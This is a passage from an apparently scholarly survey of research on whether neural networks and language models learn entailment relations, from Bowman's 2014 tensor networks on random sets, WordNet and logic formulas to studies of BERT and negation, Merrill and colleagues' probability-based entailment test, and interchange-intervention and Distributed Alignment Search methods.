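Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for direction in the model's computation instead. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, they fitted a linear map from a model's internal vector for a concept at an earlier layer to its vector for the parent concept at a later layer, such as from *Tokyo* to *Japan*. The map goes from a concept to its parent, so it has a direction even if the vectors don't. They tested the map on branches of the hierarchy that they hadn't used to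 fit it. For example, they fitted it to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on places in Asia and Africa.

Across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the maps identified the right parent 74% to 84% of the time. When the team shuffled the parent labels among concepts at the same depth, accuracy fell below 2%. This control rules out the shortcut Levy and colleagues had found, because a method that only recognised typical parents would have done about as well on the shuffled labels.

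They also changed the vectors to see whether the model's predictions followed. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, while random directions almost never worked. When they edited the vector for the city of Tiberias to change its parent from Israel to Morocco, the model's answers about its region and continent changed to Northern Africa and Africa. In Qwen3 14B, the same method found the right parent for 80% of organisms but could change the prediction for only 12%. A relation can therefore be easy to read from a model's vectors even when the directions used to read it have little effect on the model's predictions.

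*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) comes closest to the region models. Xiong treats an attribute such as *can fly* as a flat boundary through the space, with the things that can fly on one side, and a concept as the overlap of the regions for all its attributes. *Eagle* then entails *bird* if eagles have the attributes of birds. A graded, asymmetric score based on this idea recovered WordNet's animal hierarchy from Llama 3.1 8B with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77.1%, compared with 66.7% for a baseline that used average vectors. Results were lower for abstract domains such as cognition, where larger models helped most.

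This geometry can represent the negation of a single attribute, because the other side of the boundary is also a half-space, but it usually can't represent the negation of a concept defined by several attributes. Something isn't a bird if it lacks any one of the attributes that define birds, and the set of all such things isn't an intersection of half-spaces.

The evidence also doesn't cover exclusion. Xiong's method can combine two concepts to find what falls under both. For *horse* and *zebra*, its top suggestions include *pony*, *stallion* and *foal*. Xiong presents these as sensible refinements, but no animal is both a horse and a zebra, so the correct answer is nothing. The larger test of this operation couldn't have revealed the problem, because it used only pairs of concepts that share a descendant in WordNet.

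## Can a small network learn the seven relations and reason with them?

Order embeddings, cones and boxes each define entailment in advance as a particular geometric relation, and each leaves out some of the seven relations. In their 2014 experiments, Bowman and colleagues instead trained a small network to classify the relation between any two words. Training adjusted the word vectors and the network together, without a predefined geometry for entailment.

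### How the network compares two words

The network looks up the embeddings x and y for the two words, in order. A comparison layer turns them into a list of features, and a classifier turns the features into seven probabilities, one for each relation. The network gets no premises when it answers. It can infer that *turtle* entails *animal* from the facts that *turtle* entails *reptile* and *reptile* entails *animal* only if training has already encoded both facts in the vectors.

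The researchers tried two comparison layers. The plain layer is:

h = f(M[x; y] + b)

Here [x; y] is x followed by y, M is a matrix of learned weights and b is a vector of learned constants. The function f acts on each number separately. It leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The neural tensor network adds a second term:

h = f(M[x; y] + b) + f(xᵀTy)

T is a stack of matrices, one for each feature. Each matrix gives a weighted sum of the products of every coordinate of x with every coordinate of y. The plain layer can only add coordinates before it applies f.

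The universe of seven elements from the permutation argument shows why products are useful. Write each word as a list of ones and zeros, so that *turtle*, which applies to elements 1 and 2, is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and *reptile* is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product x · y is then the number of elements the two words share. If n(x) is the number of elements in x, the four regions have these sizes:

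| Region | Size | turtle, reptile | turtle, chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ∩ y | x · y | 2 | 0 |
| x ∩ y′ | n(x) − x · y | 0 | 2 |
| x′ ∩ y | n(y) − x · y | 1 | 1 |
| x′ ∩ y′ | 7 − n(x) − n(y) + x · y | 4 | 4 |

We can tell from the zeros that the relations are forward entailment and alternation. A tensor layer can compute x · y with a single identity matrix. A plain layer needs a separate feature for each of the seven elements, such as f(xᵢ + yᵢ − 1), which is 1 if both words apply to element i and close to 0 otherwise. So a plain layer can also compute x · y in principle, but it has to learn a more complicated solution.

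Nobody has shown that the trained networks use anything like this solution. Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) conceded in a companion paper on the same networks, *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, that inspecting the learned weights gave them little insight. Comparing the tensor layer with the plain layer also isn't purely a test of multiplication, because at the sizes that worked best in the first paper, the tensor layer has about 13,000 weights and the plain layer has about 1,700.

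### Eighty random sets

In the first experiment, the "words" were 80 names for random sets drawn from a universe of seven elements. Pairing every name with every name gives 6,400 statements, such as "p₁ entails p₃". The network trained on half of them, and the other 3,200 were held out. Of these, 240 did not follow from the training statements, which left 2,960 derivable test items.

| | Tensor | Plain |
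|---|---|---|
| First paper: training statements | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| First paper: derivable test items | 98.1% | 84.8% |
| First paper: other test items | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Companion paper, 2015 version: training statements | 100% | 99.8% |
| Companion paper, 2015 version: derivable test items | 99.6% | 94.0% |

The first paper reports the same scores in its 2014 version and in the published symposium version, so the two papers do disagree about the plain network. Neither explains why. The first paper used vectors with 11 coordinates and the AdaGrad training method, while the companion paper used 15 coordinates and AdaDelta. The training scores suggest that these changes made the difference, because the plain network couldn't fit even its training statements in the first paper but fitted nearly all of them in the companion paper. The first paper had called it "possible but not likely" that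 a different learning algorithm would fix the plain network's problems. That now looks too pessimistic, but the plain network in the companion paper still makes far more mistakes on the test than the other network, even though both fit the training data.

One of those mistakes was on the pair p₆ and p₂₄. In the training data, p₆ and p₂₈ are related by cover, and p₂₈ is the negation of p₂₄. Cover joined with negation gives reverse entailment, so p₂₄ entails p₆. The tensor network got this right, but the plain network predicted independence.

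A network that always guessed independence would be right on 53.8% of the statements. Among pairs of sets that are neither empty nor universal, only one in 126 is a negation, so a network could get every negation wrong and still score about 99%. The companion paper therefore also reports an F1 score that weights the relations equally, which is 95.5% for the tensor network and 87.0% for the plain one.

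The test is also easier than it sounds, because the 6,400 statements include both "p₁ entails p₃" and its mirror image, "p₃ is entailed by p₁". If the split was random, about half of the test statements had their mirror image in the training set, and a network could answer those by reversing one fact instead of combining two. The papers don't give separate scores for the test statements that require combining facts.

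A proof system would have no answer for the 240 underivable items, yet both networks did much better than chance on them. Bowman and colleagues took this as a sign that trained models can be more powerful than rigid proof systems, because they also pick up statistical cues about the underlying sets. I think this may be a strength, but it also obscures how much of the networks' accuracy comes from reasoning with the relations.

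If the networks can answer without a derivation, a correct answer on a derivable item doesn't show that they derived it. They may instead have learned an approximate representation of the 80 sets and used it to work out the relations. Unlike a rule in the join table, which applies to any three expressions, these networks can't predict relations for an 81st set until further training gives it a vector.

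### Three thousand nouns from WordNet

The second experiment used real words. Bowman and colleagues took 3,217 nouns that WordNet lists under *organism* and used 36,772 pairs of them, each labeled hypernym, hyponym or coordinate. Coordinate nouns share an immediate hypernym, and this label stood in for exclusion.

With all the training data, the tensor network reached 99.95% accuracy on held-out pairs and the plain network reached 99.37%. Always guessing the most common label would get 37%. With 11% of the training data, or about 3,600 pairs in which a noun appears a little over twice on average, both networks still got about 91%.

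The task has a shortcut, which probably explains such a high score from so little data. Every pair in the data has one of the three labels, so the network never sees two unrelated nouns. A hypernym is always higher in the hierarchy than its hyponym, and coordinate terms are normally at the same level. A network could therefore answer almost every question by learning only each noun's depth in the hierarchy, without learning which nouns are related. Such a network would also label *animal* a hypernym of *oak*. Comparing two depths takes only subtraction, not multiplication, which may be why the plain network did so well here even though it had difficulty with the random sets. This shortcut is similar to the typical-hypernym one that Levy and colleagues found.

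The random split makes the test even easier. The researchers extracted every instance of the hypernym and hyponym relations, so each pair should also occur in reverse. With 10% of the pairs held out, the reverse of a test pair would be in the training data about nine times in ten. The data also include indirect links, so many other pairs follow by transitivity. Chaining known links was a strong baseline in Vendrov and colleagues' test. Holding out whole branches of the hierarchy and adding unrelated pairs would have made a much better test.

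Distributional vectors barely mattered in the experiment. Starting from GloVe vectors instead of random ones never raised the average score by more than 0.7 points. The paper described GloVe as helpful when training data were scarce, but in his thesis Bowman called it "only marginally helpful". GloVe may have made training more reliable, since some runs that started from random vectors learned nothing and gave every pair the same label, but the averages exclude those runs.

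### Longer formulas than the network has seen

To test whether a network can handle sentence structure as well as single words, Bowman and colleagues used a tree-structured network. It builds a vector for each phrase from the vectors for its two parts, repeating until it reaches the whole sentence. It does this separately for the premise and the hypothesis, then compares the two vectors as before. The layer that combines the parts can also be plain or tensor.

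They began with formulas of propositional logic, built from six variables with *and*, *or* and *not*. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign true or false to the six variables, and each formula corresponds to the set of assignments that make it true. The seven relations therefore apply to formulas as they do to words. For example, *not (not p₁ and not p₂)* is equivalent to *p₁ or p₂*.

The networks trained on 60,000 pairs of formulas, with up to four operators in the longer formula of each pair. On new pairs of that size, the plain tree network got over 98% right and the tensor version over 99%. A baseline that added up the word vectors got at most 67% right even on its training data, so the tree networks were clearly using the formulas' structure. But accuracy fell steadily as the test formulas grew to twelve operators.

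The tensor network did better than the plain network on short formulas, but it got worse faster as formulas grew longer. Bowman and colleagues suspected that it had learned to interpret many particular tree shapes instead of learning a general way to combine parts. It had about eight times as many weights for combining parts as the plain network, which gave it more room to do this. The multiplicative term, which helped with single words, gave no advantage here.

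Both networks received the correct tree for each formula. In his thesis, Bowman compared them with an LSTM, which reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary. He gave the LSTM the brackets as extra tokens. After training on formulas with up to four operators, its accuracy dropped by about ten points on formulas with five, compared with three points for the worst tree network. The LSTM had to train on formulas with up to ten operators to match the best tree network trained on up to four. So a network can learn to use brackets without a tree built into it, but it needs far more data.

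### Quantifiers, negation and photo captions

The next experiment used short sentences in simplified English, with ten quantifiers, five nouns, four verbs and *not*. One training pair, "most turtles swim" and "no turtles move", has the label alternation. The plain tree network got 99.2% on new sentences and the tensor version 99.7%.

These scores are less impressive next to the baseline, which added up the word vectors without regard to order and scored 93.9%. The test also left out some of the hardest cases. The networks learned to reproduce labels from a program for MacCartney and Manning's logic, and Bowman notes that the data omit any pair the program could not label, including those that depend on de Morgan's laws.

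An earlier experiment shows how much the random split matters. In *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, Bowman (2013) trained a tensor tree network on similar sentences and got 100% accuracy with a random split. He then withheld whole patterns of reasoning from training. When he removed one pattern relating *most* and *no*, the network still got every example right, and it got 93.6% when he removed every example that paired those two quantifiers. But it got 0% on the pattern relating *some* and *no*, however much he withheld. For *two* and *all*, it got 0% when he removed the pattern for a single verb and 100% when he removed it for every verb, which is hard to explain if the network had learned a rule.

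For *some* and *no*, the network usually answered alternation when the correct answer was negation. Bowman suggested that natural logic itself could derive only alternation from the remaining examples, by going from *some* to *most* and then from *most* to *no*. That derivation doesn't quite work, because the first step is reverse entailment, and joining reverse entailment with alternation gives no definite result.

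Finally, Bowman and colleagues tried the models on SICK, which has about 10,000 pairs of English sentences with the usual three labels. Because SICK was small, they added 600,000 automatically labelled caption pairs to the training data and started from GloVe vectors. The tensor network scored 76.9%, the plain one 74.9% and the sum of word vectors 73.4%. The tensor network outscored eight of the 18 entries in the original SICK competition, whose winner scored 84.6%.

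The tree networks correctly classified all the sampled pairs that differed only by a negation, such as "a little girl is playing the violin" and "there is no girl playing the violin". But the sum of word vectors got 96% of them, probably because *no* in one sentence is a strong sign of contradiction in SICK. The tensor network did better than the sum on active and passive versions of a sentence, with 88% against 76%. Both got 72% on pairs where one word or phrase replaced another, which is the category closest to natural logic's single edits.

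Before the network compared two sentences, the researchers replaced any phrase that appeared in both with a single word. This made it somewhat easier for the network to match corresponding parts of the sentences.

### What a sentence vector loses

*Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens without that help. Each sentence had two quantifiers and could include adjectives, an adverb and a negation, as in "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock". The quantifiers were *every*, *not every*, *some* and *no*, and each other word class had 100 words. To keep the word relations trivial, any two different words in the same position were independent. A theorem prover supplied the labels.

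The networks trained on 500,000 pairs. The last column shows their accuracy on pairs that are neutral only because some of the words differ:

| Network | All test pairs | Neutral because words differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 26.9% |
| Tree network | 96.0% | 31.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8% | 35.7% |
| Aligned tree network | 99.9% | 98.1% |

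The LSTM and the tree network failed almost completely on one kind of example, despite an overall score of 96%. One such pair is "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and "every wild baker sells some rock". The sentences are neutral, because Swiss bakers aren't wild bakers and rubbing isn't selling. The networks had mostly kept only the quantifiers, the negations and whether each optional slot was filled. With only that information, the second sentence looks like the first with its adverb removed, which would be an entailment, so the networks labelled the pair that way.

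Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. These networks compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, and the quantifiers are so frequent and complicated that information about the other words is lost. Doubling the vectors from 100 to 200 coordinates made almost no difference. Attention, which gives a network access to individual words of the premise, was meant to solve this, but no run with attention scored above 60% on the difficult pairs.

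The aligned tree network pairs each word in the premise with the word in the same position in the hypothesis, computes a vector for the relation between them, and combines these relations up the tree. It never builds a vector for either sentence. Once it has computed that *baker* and *baker* are equivalent, it no longer needs the meaning of *baker*. Natural logic works the same way, since the rules of projection need the relation between two words and not the words themselves.

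So the result supports natural logic's way of organising an inference more than it supports sentence vectors. But it relied on a perfect alignment, which the researchers could supply because every sentence followed one template, with a special token for each empty slot. In ordinary text, the alignment has to be found, and MacCartney and Manning's theory also leaves open how to do that.

### When is a test fair?

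A network can fail because it learns badly or because its training data don't contain the answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, tried to separate these causes. They call a training set fair if a simple lookup program can learn the task perfectly from it. The program records what each function in the logic does to each input, so a fair training set must show every function acting on every possible input. For example, it must include *no* applied to each relation it can take as input.

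By this standard, Bowman's 2013 tests with withheld patterns were unfair. Geiger and colleagues say the same of a test by Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, who withheld every example of de Morgan's laws for quantifiers and argued that networks trained on Bowman's data hadn't found a general solution.

Geiger and colleagues then built the smallest training sets that were still fair, using the same kind of sentence as before. They also gave the networks the correct relation for every pair of phrases inside the sentences, and every network failed without these labels. With them, the four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on three equally common labels. The LSTM scored 98% on its training data but 53% on the test. The aligned tree network scored 80%, and a version with a tensor layer scored 90%, so the multiplicative term helped again.

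This is stronger evidence than any of the random splits provides. The lookup program gets 100% from the same data, so the data contains enough information to solve the task. Even a network with the right tree and alignment built in scores lower.

The definition works less well for unfair tests, because a learner with useful assumptions can still pass them. For instance, a learner that assumes *no* means *not some* can work out how *no* behaves from *not* and *some* alone. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) disputes the definition and notes some confusion over whether it gives a sufficient or a necessary condition for a fair training set. The dispute matters because all three tests of new sentence structures in COGS, a popular test of generalisation, would count as unfair.

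### The same logic with transformers

Transformers replaced LSTMs and tree networks in most language research, and several teams have trained them on the propositional formulas from 2014. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, found that a transformer and an LSTM did about equally well when both trained on formulas of every length. When both models trained only on formulas with up to six operators, the LSTM did better on longer ones.

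Later studies used the same limit of six operators and tested on seven to twelve. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) cites earlier scores of about 50% for a transformer at every length, but its own transformer got 91% at seven operators. As with the plain network in 2014, an early failure turned out to be partly a matter of how the researchers set up the network. The decline with length remained. The table combines these results with those from *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (2024):

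| Network | 7 operators | 12 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 91% | 52–54% |
| Gated universal transformer | 96% | 52% |
| Neural Data Router, 15 layers | 94% | 74% |
| Sparse universal transformer | 98% | 81% |
| CRvNN | 98% | 92% |

The three modified transformers reuse their layers, so they can repeat an operation as often as a formula requires. The gated version and the Neural Data Router can also leave a token unchanged while they work on the part of the formula nested inside it. CRvNN is a recursive network that works out the formula's tree itself and gradually deletes the tokens it has finished with. The network closest to the 2014 design therefore performs best on long formulas, even though it isn't given the tree.

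Studies of other logics have found much the same gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar structure. Mul and Zuidema (2019) trained recurrent networks on entailment in first-order logic and got nearly perfect scores on new sentences made of known words. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) trained a transformer to decide whether a propositional formula can be true, and its accuracy fell sharply when formulas had more variables than those in training. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), transformers fine-tuned on one set of syllogism-like problems didn't do particularly well even on a simpler set.

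In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a large family of tasks, a transformer with enough training data learns abstract relations and applies them to symbols it has never seen, while classical fully connected networks fail to do so. These relations include the kind that Geiger and colleagues' networks failed to track, such as whether two positions hold the same word. The theorem doesn't cover relations like the one between *turtle* and *reptile*, which no network can know without some information about both words.

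All the networks so far answer in one pass, without writing down intermediate relations. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) tests whether writing them down helps, using the simplest join, the transitive one. Its symbols form branching chains, and a transformer trains on pairs that are close together and then judges pairs further apart. The transformer's accuracy drops quickly as the number of branches grows if it has to answer directly, but stays high if it first writes out the steps in between.

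## Do language models trained on text learn entailment and compute it step by step?

Bowman's small networks learned from pairs of expressions labeled with the correct relation. Pretraining gives a language model no such labels, but text still contains evidence about entailment, because what people write next depends partly on what they have already written.

### Reading entailment off probabilities

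Someone who has just written "I have two cats" probably won't continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation because it is consistent with the first sentence and adds information.

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that an ideal language model's probabilities determine which sentences entail which, if the people who produce the text follow certain principles. A model is ideal if its probabilities exactly match those of the people who produce the text. As in natural logic, a sentence stands for the set of situations in which it is true.

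The simplest version assumes speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x and then y. Then x entails y exactly when:

p(xy) = p(xx)

For example, suppose John has zero, one or two cats, with equal probability. A speaker who knows the number can say "John has no cats", "John has a cat" or "John has two cats" if it is true, or can stop. The speaker has three options if John has two cats and two options otherwise.

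- p(two cats, a cat) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- p(two cats, two cats) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- p(a cat, two cats) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- p(a cat, a cat) = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 13/108

The first two probabilities are equal, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The last two differ, so the reverse entailment fails. This works in general because p(xx) is a sum of positive amounts, one for each situation in which x is true, while p(xy) includes only the amounts for situations in which y is also true. The two sums are therefore equal only if y is true whenever x is.

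Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. A speaker with beliefs w who has just said x says y with a probability proportional to:

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

I is the information that y adds for a listener who has fully taken in x, c is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, and only its cost matters. We don't know the cost, but we can cancel it out by looking at a case where y certainly adds nothing, which is when the speaker has just said y. If # marks the end of a text, the test is that x entails y exactly when:

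p(xy) / p(x#) = p(yy) / p(y#)

Each side is a ratio comparing saying y with stopping. The right side gives this ratio when y is completely redundant, so the two sides are equal if y is just as redundant after x.

This result is compatible with the permutation argument, because someone could recover every entailment and still not know which things the words apply to. Merrill and colleagues claim only that an ideal model encodes meaning in an inferentialist sense. They also proved that some rule for recovering entailment exists for any kind of speaker, as long as any two languages with different entailments assign different probabilities to at least one text. But this second theorem doesn't specify the rule.

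The test is hard to apply by counting sentences because most sentences are too rare. The team estimates that each extra word multiplies the amount of text needed by about 21. Testing four-word sentences takes about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and testing ten-word sentences takes ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the formula also needs p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Because people rarely do that, a model can predict text very well and still estimate p(yy) badly.

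Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with three possible situations and simulated Gricean speakers. Entailed pairs scored much closer to the predicted value than other pairs did. A simple model that predicted each item from the previous two separated the two kinds of pair better than raw counts did. The researchers doubted that the large language models of 2022 would do the same for English.

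### The test works backwards on real text

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers tried it. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, used probabilities from six families of language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, on four NLI datasets including MNLI. They wrote the test as a score:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x#) − log p(yy) + log p(y#)

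According to the theory, the score is 0 when x entails y and higher when it doesn't. The theorem has an erratum, however, because a score near 0 can also come from a rare pair of sentences that nearly contradict each other. The formula averages over situations, so a large increase in y's probability in the few situations where y is true can cancel a large decrease in the rest.

The score did separate entailment from non-entailment well above chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences got higher scores, which means the models predicted that people would follow a sentence with something it entails. The pattern was the same when the team left out contradictions. Models that predicted web text better also did better on the reversed test. In one 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy on three of the datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training.

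To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundancy in real text. They took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and used two trained classifiers and a manual check to find cases where the first five entail the sixth. They found such cases in 0.24% of the Wikipedia samples and 1.88% of the samples from one news collection. Under cautious assumptions, a speaker who always avoids redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most about once in 20,000 sentences.

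Some of these entailed sentences repeat a point for emphasis. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others are summaries or conclusions, as when a review lists the faults of some oysters and ends by calling them disappointing. The team first tried to explain the reversal by supposing that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener misses something, but the test was still reversed when they corrected for this. They think explanations are a more promising answer, because people often give reasons and then state the conclusion, which makes an entailed sentence more likely than an unrelated one.

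The score may simply reflect similarity of topic. An entailed sentence is usually about the same subject as its premise, and language models assign higher probability to text that stays on its subject. The team compared the score with a baseline based on sentence length, but that doesn't rule this out. If topic explains much of the result, the score has the same weakness as cosine similarity. The tests on particular constructions are some evidence against this, because the original direction worked better for *and* and *or*, and mostly for numbers too, even though the sentences in those pairs share nearly all their words.

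The theorem shows that a perfect learner could learn about entailment from text, and the experiment shows that real models' probabilities carry some information about it. Neither result shows how a model works out a particular entailment.

### BERT ignores "not", then learns it

The interaction between word relations and negation is a natural place to test whether models compute entailment step by step, because natural logic specifies exactly what the intermediate step should be. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset for this purpose in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It has 2,678 sentence pairs, in each of which the hypothesis is the premise with one noun replaced by a more general or more specific one from WordNet.

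For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Reversing the two sentences gives a neutral pair, and removing *not* from both sentences swaps the labels. The dataset has 1,202 pairs in which the replaced noun is under *not* and 1,476 in which it isn't. The sentences are all lightly edited from SNLI, which also contains the replacement nouns, so a model's failure is unlikely to come from unfamiliar words or grammar.

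The main model was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 after training it on plain text to fill in missing words. Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned it on SNLI.

| Training after pretraining | SNLI | MoNLI without *not* | MoNLI with *not* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |
| SNLI, then some negated MoNLI pairs | 90.5% | – | 90.0% |

Guessing would score about 50% on MoNLI, so BERT's 2.2% means that it almost always gave the opposite of the correct answer. Its answers evidently reflected the fact that flowers are plants but treated the negated sentences as if *not* were absent. SNLI had few examples that could have trained it to do otherwise, because only 38 of its training pairs have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, made almost no difference.

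Fine-tuning on negated pairs fixed the problem. The nouns replaced in the test pairs had not appeared in those training pairs, so BERT could not have succeeded by memorizing the answer for each pair of nouns. Success depended heavily on pretraining. Without training on SNLI, BERT scored 96.7% on the negated test pairs with pretraining and 62.3% without it. ESIM, an LSTM-based network, dropped from 98.0% to 35.5% without GloVe vectors.

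GloVe vectors had barely helped in Bowman's WordNet experiment, probably because most of the test nouns there also occurred in the training pairs. When the test nouns are new, the network has to learn their relation elsewhere, and text is evidently a good source. However, MoNLI never pairs unrelated nouns, so a network only needs to know which noun is more general. The negated test set is also narrow, with 152 of its 200 pairs built around either *dog* or *building*.

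### From probes to interchange interventions

A network can give correct answers without computing the word relation as a separate step. Geiger and colleagues wrote down the algorithm they were looking for:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, forward or reverse entailment.
2. If the sentences contain *not*, reverse the relation.
3. Return the result.

They first used probes to look for the relation from step 1. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. They probed three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers: the two nouns and the special token whose vector BERT uses for its final answer. Probes predicted the word relation accurately in 34 of these 36 places. They also trained probes on random labels to check that the original probes weren't just memorising examples.

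These results don't show that BERT uses the relation. The vector for *pug* has to identify the word somehow, and a probe can predict from the word alone that *pug* is the more specific one of the pair. The probe may be computing the relation itself, from information that BERT never combines in this way. Even where a probe finds the relation, BERT's answer may not depend on it.

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information it stores. The researchers run BERT on one pair of sentences, save the vector at some location, and substitute it for the vector at the same location while BERT processes another pair. For example, the second pair might replace *trees* with *elms* under *not*. The word relation is reverse entailment, *not* turns it into forward entailment, and the correct label is entailment. The researchers then insert the vector from a pair that replaces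 *pugs* with *dogs*. If BERT uses this vector to store the word relation, it should now treat the relation in the second pair as forward entailment. *Not* should reverse that relation, and the answer should change to neutral. If the two pairs have the same word relation, swapping their vectors should leave the answer unchanged.

Testing all 36 places on every combination of pairs would have taken too much computing, so the team used a random sample to pick the most promising one, the vector for the replacement noun at the third layer. They made about seven million swaps there and searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. The largest group had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37.

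If the swaps had made BERT's answers random, a group of more than 20 would almost never have occurred. That is an easy threshold to pass, though, because a network tends to respond similarly to similar words and its responses to swaps are not independent. The group of 98 contains less than 4% of the dataset and only 13 of its 69 distinct specific nouns. The researchers concluded that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm. The evidence supports that conclusion for some related words. The true extent could be larger, since they tested one location and didn't search exhaustively.

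This way of comparing a network with an algorithm became known as causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if we can match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network so that changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. Geiger and colleagues credit Icard, who proved the projectivity calculus sound, with the idea that an algorithm can serve as a causal model.

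In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied the same question by changing the models' inputs. They took pairs such as "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar" and replaced either the sentence around the nouns or the nouns themselves. Some replacements should change the label, because they change the monotonicity of the context or the relation between the nouns, while others should not. They counted how often the prediction changed in each case to measure a model's sensitivity to relevant changes and its robustness to irrelevant ones. BERT-like models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently, and the results confirmed two suspected biases, towards treating contexts as upward monotone and towards ignoring negation.

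Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues had earlier combined probes with interventions in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023). They removed the dimensions that a probe had selected and, separately, removed all the others. They also described pitfalls that can hide the real effect of such changes, so removing what a probe finds isn't necessarily a reliable test of what the network uses.

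### Matching events and comparing polarity

All of these models were trained specifically on NLI. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether general language models carry out a similar computation without that training. The model receives one or three assumptions and a claim, and has to decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be false, while "John visited PlaceB" cannot be determined.

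According to their hypothesis, the model checks two things. Let z be the content of a sentence, meaning its subject, verb and object without any negation, and let its polarity p be +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. For assumption i and claim c:

mᵢ = 1 if zᵢ = zc, and 0 otherwise

ρᵢ = pᵢ × pc

r = m₁ρ₁ + m₂ρ₂ + …

The matching variable mᵢ is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The relative polarity ρᵢ is +1 if their polarities agree and −1 if they don't. At most one assumption may match the claim, so r is +1 (true), −1 (false) or 0 (unknown). In the example, mᵢ = 1 and ρᵢ = −1 × 1 = −1 for the first claim, so it is false. For the second claim, mᵢ = 0, so the polarities make no difference.

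In natural logic, the three values correspond to equivalence, negation and independence. The product −1 × −1 = 1 matches the join table's rule that negation joined with negation gives equivalence. The hypothesis doesn't include the other four relations.

The team first checked whether models could do the task. They tested seven open models of about the same size and recorded which of the three answers each model assigned the highest probability as the next token.

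| Model | Assumption matches | No assumption matches | One of three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The last two models answered "true" to almost everything. Doan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini more closely, but lacked the computing power to include Gemma 3. With three assumptions, adding or removing a negation in the matching one shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing the same in one of the others. In Phi-4 Mini, the shift was 15 times as large.

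### Swapping part of a vector

The BERT experiment swapped whole vectors, but a whole vector usually carries other information as well, such as which words are in the sentence. Doan and colleagues used a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which learns which directions within the vector to swap. If B is a matrix whose columns are the learned directions, the new vector is:

h_new = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

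The base is the prompt the model is answering, and the source is the prompt that supplies the new value. For example, if a vector had two coordinates and the learned direction were the first, a base of (3, 1) and a source of (5, 4) would give (5, 1). The real subspaces had 64 dimensions and could point in any direction. The training adjusted only B, not the language model.

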